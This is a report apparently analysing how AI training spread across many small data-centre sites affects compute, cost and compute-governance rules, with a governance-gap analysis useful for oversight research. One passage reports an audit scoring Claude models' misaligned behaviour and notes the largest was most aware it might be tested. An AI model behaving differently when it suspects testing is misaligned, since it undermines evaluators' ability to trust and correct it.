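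The experiment was more successful at coping with sites that come and go. A coordinator assigned each site a small block of training data at a time and took it back if the site stopped responding. Over almost 24 hours, sites dropped out four times. The coordinator recovered the 1.2% of blocks they had been holding, and no data was lost or used twice. Nobody had to decide in advance how much data each site should process, and Frontier processed 5.5 times as much as Snellius. A fleet whose sites have to cut their power on hot afternoons would need a system like this.

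## How much training compute could a fleet of small sites gather, and who would use it?

Ten 5-megawatt sites filled with H100s could together perform about 10^26 FLOP in three months. Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. But training across separate sites would waste some of this compute, and a developer would also need a lot of compute for research before it could train a model as good as those. Renting one large cluster will usually work better, so the most likely users are developers who can't rent one or whose chips are already in several places.

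### From chips to training compute

A site's training compute over a given period is:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A 5-megawatt site with 3,500 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 10^25, in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). This assumes 35% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 35% of their peak speed in practice. Ten such sites would perform roughly 10^26 FLOP in the same period.

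Earlier examples were based on chips reaching 40% of peak speed while computing. Using 35% here leaves about an eighth of the time for repairs, power cuts and exchanging updates. Exchanges took 5.5% of the time in Covenant-72B's training run and 18% in INTELLECT-1's, so an eighth is plausible for a fleet with decent links.

The hardware makes a bigger difference. If the 5 megawatts must also power cooling, the site holds only 2,500 to 2,900 H100s and performs 7 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. With GB200 processors and 5 megawatts of IT power, it performs 1.6 × 10^25. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic would double an H100's peak speed. The gain is 4.4-fold on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

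Training efficiency determines how much of this compute is useful. The table shows the useful compute from 90 days of training at three efficiency levels.

| Fleet | Before losses | Efficiency 0.9 | Efficiency 0.7 | Efficiency 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 5 MW sites, H100s | 9.5 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Ten 5 MW sites, GB200s | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
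| Ten 20 MW sites, GB200s | 6.5 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| EPRI's 25 planned sites at their largest, GB200s | 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

In Charles and colleagues' largest tests, efficiency was about 0.94 with four copies and 0.8 with eight, but figures for more copies are mostly extrapolations. Their formula gives 0.7 for four or five sites and 0.4 for about 45. Epoch AI reads the same experiments slightly more favourably, and estimates that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run in one cluster.

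| 5 MW sites with H100s | Before losses | Efficiency, Charles and colleagues' formula | Efficiency, Epoch AI's pattern | Useful compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 5.5–6.1 × 10^25 |
| 25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.1–1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 3.1–3.9 × 10^26 |

By these estimates, doubling the number of sites raises useful compute by only 70% to 75%. Both estimates may be too pessimistic for large models, which seem to lose less efficiency when trained across several sites. For ten sites, an efficiency of 0.6 is cautious and 0.8 is optimistic.

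An operator can also reduce the loss by choosing fewer, larger sites. Five 20-megawatt sites hold as many chips as twenty 5-megawatt sites. But Charles and colleagues' formula gives five sites an efficiency of 0.68 and twenty sites 0.48, so the five larger ones provide 40% more useful compute.

Ordinary links could probably carry the traffic for a run of this size. With about 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model with a trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. Ten H100 sites sharing batches of 63 million tokens would take about 27 seconds per step. If they exchanged 4-bit updates every 100 steps and spread the traffic evenly, as in Streaming DiLoCo, each site would need to send about 2.7 gigabits per second. Google's test across the United States used links of about that speed, but it trained a model with only 12 billion parameters. Even the largest model trained with DiLoCoX was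 only about a tenth of the size in this example. Settings that work for those models could fail at a trillion parameters.

### When is scattered compute worth buying?

Suppose compute costs p per FLOP in a single cluster and q per FLOP at scattered sites, and the scattered run has a training efficiency of e. Each useful FLOP from the scattered sites then costs q/e. They are the cheaper choice only if:

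q/e < p

At an efficiency of 0.7, scattered compute has to be more than 30% cheaper than compute in a large cluster to save money. If an H100 in a large cluster rents for $2.95 an hour, a scattered H100 has to rent for less than $2.07. The limit is $2.66 at an efficiency of 0.9 and $1.18 at 0.4. No H100 rent reported between October 2025 and November 2026 was as low as $1.18.

Renting the 35,000 chips of a ten-site fleet for 90 days at $2.95 per chip-hour would cost about $223 million. If the fleet were 57% as efficient as a single cluster, the cluster could do the same work for about $128 million. Guards and technicians at the ten sites would add only $2 million or $3 million, so nearly all of the extra cost comes from lost efficiency.

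The discount for small clusters is unknown, but older chips are cheaper. In late November 2026, H100s cost about 22% less than B200s for the same arithmetic, so H100s spread across several sites could compete with a single B200 cluster if their efficiency were above 0.78. Under Charles and colleagues' formula, only training runs on one or two sites exceed that level, although eight copies of Google's 2.4-billion-parameter model barely reached it.

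The rule assumes that the developer can choose between the two, but a start-up that can't find a large cluster may have to choose between a fleet and a single small site. One 5-megawatt H100 site would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and the model would be badly out of date by then. Ten sites with an efficiency of 0.57 could do the same useful work in about five and a half months, and many developers would pay extra to finish that much sooner.

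Compute is also much cheaper for an owner whose chips are idle. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 and everything around it use about 11 cents of electricity an hour. Even at an efficiency of 0.1, running idle chips would then cost less than renting at $2.95 an hour. A developer might also accept a higher price to avoid rules that apply only to large clusters.

### How far is this from the frontier?

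In December 2025, decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4, but Epoch AI found that they were catching up. Their compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI's main doubt was not about bandwidth. It calculated that using 4-bit updates and sending only a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, and therefore about 64 times the training compute. Sending updates while the chips keep working could allow a further fourfold increase in compute. Together, these changes would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

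Epoch AI was less sure that decentralised projects could gather enough chips, and used two existing networks to estimate how many they might get. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed it could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about enough to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment and buildings, which is enough money to pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt. Such a site could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but probably would not reach the frontier this decade.

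Their growth has probably slowed since then. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did in 2024. At 20-fold a year, compute would have grown more than 30-fold in that time. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they give little reason to expect decentralised training to catch up sooner than Epoch AI predicted.

A fleet doesn't face the same limit, because its operator can buy or rent data-centre chips instead of recruiting thousands of strangers. The largest active network that Epoch AI found was Templar, run by Covenant AI, with an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A single 5-megawatt site of H100s running at 35% utilisation is faster, at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Two such sites would match Folding@home's peak speed.

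### Anthropic's figure

In December 2026, Anthropic gave the first good evidence that frontier models also need less training compute than outsiders had thought. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its pretraining results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records.

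According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he also said many of the models used considerably less. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run.

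Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He suspects that Anthropic's largest models, in the Mythos and Fable series, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and suggests 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable 5 model. But he has lowered his estimate for the company's smaller Opus 4 models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000, which seven 5-megawatt sites could hold.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, published a few days before Kaplan's article, reports a much higher figure. In it, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. This is a round number, and Sacks gave it while arguing that a proposed regulatory threshold was too low. Anthropic's statement is better evidence for its own models, though other companies may use more.

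| Training run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^23 |
| A network like Folding@home, 100 days | 2 × 10^25 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 |
| Ten 5 MW sites with H100s, 90 days, before losses | about 10^26 |
| Fable 5, Nesov's suggestion | 3 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |
| Leading models, according to Sacks | about 10^27 |
| A network as valuable as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10^27 |

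A fleet of ten 5-megawatt sites with GB200s would need an efficiency of 0.61 to perform 10^26 useful FLOP in 90 days. The two estimates above give about that efficiency for ten sites, so a fleet of this size could match the training compute of many Claude models from 2026.

Kaplan's prediction matters even more for how the gap changes over time. If the best models needed five times more compute every year, a fleet's compute would have to grow just as fast to keep the gap from widening. But if runs stay near 10^26 FLOP, an operator can narrow the gap by installing better chips, without adding sites.

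However, an outside developer with 10^26 FLOP could not simply reproduce one of these models. Anthropic can train them with so little compute because of algorithms and data that it has mostly kept to itself. A developer whose methods are a third as efficient would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 90 H100 sites instead of 22 by Charles and colleagues' formula. The number of sites grows proportionally more than the compute because each additional site contributes less than the one before.

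### Compute outside the final training run

To find better algorithms, a developer has to test many ideas that don't work. It also needs compute to generate training data and serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example of how an AI company might report its compute use, with 64% going to research to make models more capable, 19% going to customers, and 7% idle. Because compute has so many uses, a company's largest training run is a poor guide to its total needs. Anthropic has begun to publish its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

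A 10^26 FLOP training run is small relative to the leading developers' computing capacity. At 35% utilisation, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could do that much computation in about two days.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research compute affects progress:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

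Suppose a fleet operator has as many researchers as OpenAI, of equal skill, and 35,000 H100s for research. OpenAI used about half its compute for research, about 25 times as much as this operator would have. By this formula, the fleet operator would improve its algorithms a little under a quarter as fast as OpenAI. The formula's exponents are uncertain, and a smaller developer can copy published ideas. But a fleet that could train one impressive model might still fall behind on the next.

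The fleet would also have to keep growing to maintain its share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity for running AI agents 4.6-fold. Fleets built for inference may therefore have plenty of paying customers, and using their chips for training would mean giving up that revenue.

Starting from an existing open model would save much of this compute. A fleet could then concentrate on reinforcement learning, which is easier to divide among sites. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI. With the same split, small sites could supply 80% of the compute without averaging separately trained copies of the model.

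Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model even without better pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored about 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result.

Kaplan worries that relying on reinforcement learning in this way could make models less safe. Anthropic audited four Claude models that had gone through later training together, and those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Their scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test. If the pattern holds, the kind of training that suits a fleet best could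 also produce less reliable models.

### Who has a reason to train this way?

Start-ups are the most obvious candidates to train this way. Epoch AI expects training over the internet to remain something smaller companies do, since the largest can afford more efficient data centres. But even a ten-site run would cost over $200 million at recent rents, and few start-ups can pay that. Those that can may also find it easier to get a single cluster instead, now that compute is less scarce.

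Even Prime Intellect, which specialises in decentralised training, evidently still finds a single cluster more practical for some of its work. After two runs on scattered machines, it trained INTELLECT-3, which was larger than INTELLECT-2, in one place.

Some members of networks that train open models want a capable model that no single company controls. A project can tolerate low efficiency if people lend it their chips for less than the market price. Pluralis Research, for example, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network. Epoch AI thinks such projects could produce larger open models that are not very far behind the frontier.

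Public research centres often receive computing time without paying market rent. Their researchers may be able to train a bigger model only by combining small allocations on several machines. The experiment with Snellius, LUMI and Frontier aimed to do this, but it used millions of times less compute than training a frontier model does.

Countries that can't buy enough advanced chips are a more complicated case. China is the most important of these, because American export controls restrict its supply. Chinese organisations are interested in the methods. The state-owned carrier China Mobile, for example, helped to develop DiLoCoX, though that is still far from training a leading model on a fleet.

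A shortage of chips is a reason to put them in one place. If a country has 35,000 H100s spread across ten sites and trains across them at an efficiency of 0.57, moving them into one 50-megawatt building would give it 75% more useful compute. Scattered training makes sense for such a country mainly if different companies or local governments own the chips and won't give them up, or if no single site has enough power. A country with plenty of chips but little spare grid capacity has a better reason to build many small sites.

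### Why the largest developers link campuses

The largest developers can get around local grid limits without using small sites. Epoch AI has worked out how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would connect the sites.

In 100 days at 30% utilisation, the network could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as was used to train Grok 4. This assumes 8-bit arithmetic. The figure would be about half as large at the 16-bit speeds used for the fleets above.

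The sites would train in the ordinary way and exchange a full update after every batch. For a 72-trillion-parameter model, Epoch AI allows about 4.8 seconds to process each batch and a quarter of a second for the exchange. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The amount of data is a bigger problem, because each link would have to carry 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. With that bandwidth, the run would take at most 5% longer than in a single data centre, with no loss of quality.

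Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for switches. That would add less than 1% to the cost of constructing the data centres, which would be about $90 billion excluding chips.

Small sites can't spread the cost of fibre in the same way, because laying it costs about $53,000 per kilometre however much power the sites have. If 23 sites of 5 megawatts needed a network of the same length, laying the fibre would cost about $254 million. At the $12 million per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes for construction, the sites would cost about $1.4 billion, so the fibre would add 18% to the construction cost. A fleet would do better to rent ordinary connections and use DiLoCo, even though training would lose some efficiency.

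Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one. Separate sites need more permits and more complicated software, and the network links between them can fail. Future training methods might also need more communication than long links can carry. Some companies are therefore planning very large campuses, such as Crusoe's in Wyoming, which could grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts. But grid connections of more than 200 megawatts can take over four and a half years, and utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI predicts that companies will spread projects of more than 10 gigawatts over sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

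Microsoft is planning to connect its large AI data centres in different regions to train models together. Meta's Prometheus, a smaller version of the same idea, has as much computing power as about 230 small sites with H100s. A company that can link buildings of that size has little need for 5-megawatt sites. Google and Meta study training over slow connections, but Epoch AI suggests this is partly to reuse older hardware and to keep training when machines fail.

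## Which assumptions of compute governance fail when compute is scattered?

Spreading a training run over many small sites makes it harder for a regulator to find, but rarely exempts it from the law. Current laws in Europe, California and New York count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Methods that depend on the size of a site, such as satellite searches and registers of large clusters, work poorly for 5-megawatt sites. Cloud records also become less complete, and a run becomes harder to stop by force. Control over the supply of chips weakens least.

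### Fleets that nobody asks about

Regulators could miss a fleet of small data centres even if nobody is trying to avoid oversight. EPRI and its partners, for example, publicly announced their planned sites, which they are choosing for the spare power at substations. If a government registered only clusters above a certain size, its register would omit those sites. Asking the operator would probably fill the gap.

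In compute structuring, by contrast, a developer deliberately splits a training run to stay below a reporting limit. Kryś and colleagues think newer training methods make this much more feasible, but are unsure how likely developers are to try it. A developer who did would be unlikely to answer a questionnaire honestly, so a regulator would need evidence from someone else.

A fleet of small data centres built to evade oversight can look the same from outside as one built because power was scarce. Training on separate sites wastes compute, so an operator needs a reason to do it, but a wait of several years for a large grid connection is a good one. A rule that treated every fleet as suspicious would mostly catch companies that were short of power.

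### Finding a site from outside

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide ban, led by the United States and China, on building AI far more capable than humans. To enforce it, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, which are harder to find in smaller data centres. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

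A 5-megawatt site with 3,500 H100s falls in the uncertain part of this range. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate any site with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a 20-megawatt site with GB200s has about 24,000. But newer chips fit the same computing power into a smaller site, since 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 14 megawatts with H100s and a little over 8 with GB200s.

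For small sites, electricity records are more useful than satellite images because every site has a meter or its own generator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A 5-megawatt site running at full power uses 120,000 kilowatt-hours a day, over 30 times as much, so the local utility will know it has a large customer.

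But power use doesn't show what that customer is doing. Ansari notes that, without other evidence, a regulator can't tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari also notes that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A fleet that answers users' requests by day and trains at night would be even harder to classify. One site's power use also wouldn't show that the site was working with 24 others.

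The assumption that training sites are visible weakens for domestic regulation and largely fails between countries that don't trust each other. A government can demand records from utilities, landlords and chip sellers within its own borders. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to find smaller sites this way and by interviewing technicians who build data centres. A foreign government has to rely on its intelligence services, or on inspections that the other country allows. Scher and colleagues also propose short-notice inspections, because a country might deliberately undermine the search on its own territory.

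### Registering large clusters

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that contained both a training threshold and a cluster threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but it is still a useful example of how a government might define a reportable cluster. The text in the Federal Register (2023) covers machines that meet three conditions:

- They are in a single data centre.
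- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connects them.
- Together they have a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second is the 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s, which would draw some 140 megawatts. A 20-megawatt site with GB200s would reach about a quarter of the threshold at 16-bit precision and about half at 8-bit. The order did not specify a precision, but the owner would not have had to report the site in either case. Linking the site to others would not have changed this, because the definition covered only machines in one data centre.

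This cluster threshold could miss a very large training run even on a single site. At 35% utilisation, a 20-megawatt site with GB200s would take about four and a half months to perform 10^26 FLOP, the order's training threshold. The company would then have had to report the model but not the cluster that trained it.

A company training a model across many small sites would also have had to report it, since the training threshold applied regardless of location. But the order's rule for American cloud companies with foreign customers was narrower. The Commerce Department was to propose regulations requiring these companies to report certain training runs by foreigners. Until the department chose its own criteria, a run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the cluster threshold. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a model of that size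 on ten small sites belonging to one American company, and the company would not have had to report it under this rule, even if it knew what the customer was doing.

Scher and colleagues define a cluster much more broadly, as any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A 5-megawatt site with H100s has over 200 times the computing power threshold, so it would be covered on its own. The sites in a fleet would also count as one cluster when they trained a model together.

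The last part of the definition matters for fleets because a definition based on bandwidth alone might treat sites that were training one model as separate clusters. When Google trained a model across the United States, its links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Under the proposal, governments would register the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. The proposal would forbid splitting a cluster to avoid registration. Governments could not leave chips at more sites than inspectors could monitor, and the international body in charge could require them to move chips into fewer sites. Inspectors could probably monitor EPRI's 25 sites, but an operator with thousands of sites might have to close most of them.

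With a limit this low, a single Span cabinet on the side of a house would be a covered cluster. Each cabinet has about 1.5 terabytes of chip memory, while 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes. Span hopes to install 80,000 cabinets a year. Many universities would also have to register, since a few hundred chips are well over the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because that many chips, running efficiently at 8-bit precision, would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the largest training run their proposal allows. A 5-megawatt site with H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in nine or ten days at 16-bit precision. A limit above 16 H100s would affect fewer people but leave more chips unregistered.

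Any fixed limit on cluster size also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years, and one 5-megawatt site with H100s could train it in three months. Scattered training lets developers train such models on small sites sooner, but a register of large clusters would also miss the later single-site runs. This is one reason the proposal would also ban research into better algorithms.

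### Laws that count the whole run

The main AI laws in force, or about to be, use training-compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. *Article 51*, as shown on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website as of July 2026, makes no exception for compute spread across different places. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

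California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers a developer once it has started training and intends to pass the threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and counts the same stages of training. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

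The table compares these rules with one 5-megawatt site and with ten such sites training a single model together. It assumes 3,500 H100s per site and 35% utilisation. For training thresholds, it shows how long the sites would take to reach the limit.

| Rule | What it counts | Limit | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, clusters (revoked) | Peak speed in one data centre | 10^20 FLOP per second | 3.5% of the limit | 3.5% of the limit each |
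| US order of 2023, models (revoked) | Total training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 years | 3 months |
| EU AI Act | Total training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 3 months | 9 days |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Total training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 years | 3 months |
| Scher and colleagues, clusters (proposal) | Capacity of chips in one place or linked | 16 H100-equivalents | Over 200 times the limit | Over 2,000 times the limit |
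| Scher and colleagues, training ban (proposal) | Total training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 9 days | Under 1 day |

A single small site could pass the EU threshold in one season, but the threshold may rise. Ansari reports that a study for the Commission's research service recommended raising it to 10^26.

Training on separate sites can even bring a model under these laws when training it on a single cluster would not. The thresholds apply to all the operations a developer performs, including those wasted because the sites are separate. Suppose ten sites train a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP at an efficiency of 0.57. A single cluster could have produced an equally good model with about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American thresholds.

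Location can also extend a law's reach. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York, according to the bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). If one of a fleet's 25 sites were in the state, the act would arguably apply to any model trained partly at that site. The bill also defines a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, so companies that each trained part of a model under a shared plan might count as one developer. SB 53's own definitions have no such wording. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, which could matter for public research centres that pool their machines.

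The American laws have a gap for developers who start from someone else's model. California counts the original training run when it decides whether a model is a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, a company that adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to an open model is not a frontier developer, even if the combined total is over 10^26. New York's definition is almost identical.

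The gap exists whether or not the chips are scattered, but it matters especially for fleets because reinforcement learning is the easiest kind of training to divide among sites. Scher and colleagues would close it with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. One 5-megawatt site with H100s could reach that limit in a day.

### Checking the total

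All these laws depend heavily on what developers report. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to confirm that reported compute is accurate or that developers have reported every run. Scattering compute makes this weakness worse, but a regulator couldn't measure a run on one large campus from outside either.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), the study for the Commission's research service, lists four advantages of regulating by training compute. Compute tracks what models can do, developers can estimate it before releasing a model, outsiders can check it, and it broadly matches the cost of training, so the rules fall on the companies with the most money. Scattering does the most harm to outsiders' ability to check compute. It also makes compute a slightly worse measure of capability, because a scattered run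 achieves less with the same number of operations.

A regulator can still check a training run that a developer has declared. It can estimate the compute used from the chips and their running time, then again from the size of the model and the amount of training data. If the estimates disagree, something may be missing from the records. If the run is spread across many sites, the regulator has to add up the records from every site, which takes longer but is no harder in principle.

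According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines require developers to count all compute that directly contributes to changes in a model's parameters, including any used to generate training data. Compute at small sites that produce attempts for reinforcement learning would therefore probably count towards the total, even if a central cluster makes all the parameter updates.

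Finding a run that nobody has declared is much harder. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Employees can report a scattered run as easily as any other, but monitoring large clusters won't reveal a run that uses only small ones.

### What small developers have to do

Most of the duties in the American laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million, including the revenue of affiliates. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with the revenue test, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A start-up could therefore spend more than $200 million of investors' money on a training run that passes 10^26 FLOP and still not count as a large developer.

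The table shows the main duties under SB 53.

| Duty or penalty | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
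| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts include the release date, intended uses and supported languages, but not the amount of training compute or where the training took place. A small developer has to publish them only when it makes the model available to others, so one that keeps a model for its own use may not have to publish anything.

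It is also unclear what would happen to a small developer that ignored its reporting duties, since the act's section on civil penalties names only large ones. Employees who suffer retaliation can still go to court. New York requires all frontier developers to report an incident within 72 hours, but only large developers face civil penalties or must file a statement identifying the company and its main owners.

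California's legislators did this deliberately. The act says that the state should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that these companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may then require more legislation. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it. That review would be a natural place to address fleets, because outsiders will struggle to estimate the compute used in an unannounced run across many sites.

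The EU's threshold has no revenue test. The Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines since 2 August 2026. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with no revenue could still be fined up to €15 million.

### What a cloud provider can see

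If one cloud company rents out all the chips in a training run, it doesn't much matter how many buildings they are in. The company knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, because it needs those numbers for the bill. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using such records to estimate whether a customer has passed a compute threshold.

The estimate is an upper limit, since the same chips could be doing one large training run, several small ones or inference. Software can help tell these apart. Ansari describes programs that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data such as power use and network traffic. Those tests assumed cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the programs on customers who try to mislead them. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers.

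*Governing Through the Cloud* deals with customers who train part of a model with one provider and then move to another. Neither provider would see enough total compute to pass a threshold. But each could notice and report that the customer was using chips fast enough to pass it if the run continued for a few months. This check is much less useful if several providers host parts of the run at the same time, because each sees only a fraction of the total rate.

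The number of rented chips that triggers a report can also be set too high. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives about 60,000 H100s for 90 days as an example of what a customer needs to reach 10^26 operations, but about 38,000 would be enough at 16-bit precision and the 34% utilisation the paper assumes. A provider that reported only customers renting at least 60,000 chips would miss some runs above the threshold, even if it hosted all the chips itself.

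A fleet operator that owns its chips has no cloud provider to keep independent records. One that rents may be several contracts away from the companies that own the hardware. When a large neocloud resells capacity from a newcomer, the newcomer knows only the neocloud, not the operator using its chips. To address a version of this problem, the 2023 order called for rules under which American cloud companies would collect reports from their foreign resellers about foreign customers' large training runs.

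The assumption that a provider can see the whole run therefore holds when the developer rents all the data centres from one company, but fails when they belong to many owners or to the developer itself. Sharing information between providers would help when there are many owners, but not when the developer owns the data centres.

### Stopping a run

A government that fears a model is dangerous may want to stop its training or stop people from using it. Kryś and colleagues call the ability to do this "shutdownability". They point out that a government keeps some of this ability even after a developer publishes the model's files, because serving many users still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres.

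A cooperative fleet operator can stop a run with one instruction to all its sites. If the operator refuses, officials have to go to each site or ask its utility to cut the power. They may also need help from other governments, since a US court could not simply order a cluster in Asia to shut down.

Closing only some of the sites would slow the run less than proportionally. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining sites can continue training, and they lose less compute to averaging. By the earlier estimates, a fleet that lost half its sites would keep 57% to 59% of its useful compute.

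The operator also keeps the model if it loses a site, because in DiLoCo every site or group of sites has a complete copy. These copies also give the operator more places to protect against theft. Decoupled DiLoCo has one obvious point of control, the program that combines the updates. Without it, the sites could continue training, but only on separate models.

Networks of volunteers could be harder to stop than a fleet. In a fully peer-to-peer network, new machines could join without anyone's approval, and there would be no coordinator to order a stop. Kryś and colleagues found that no training network was fully peer-to-peer by July 2025. A fleet has an owner or tenant who signs contracts and pays for electricity, so a government at least has someone to hold responsible.

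### Why chip supply still matters

A training run scattered across many sites needs more chips than a run at a single site because it is less efficient, and those chips still come from the same few manufacturers. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on AI chips to remain relevant. They suggest the controls could also cover the networking inside servers and the speed of chip memory, both of which a developer still needs at each site.

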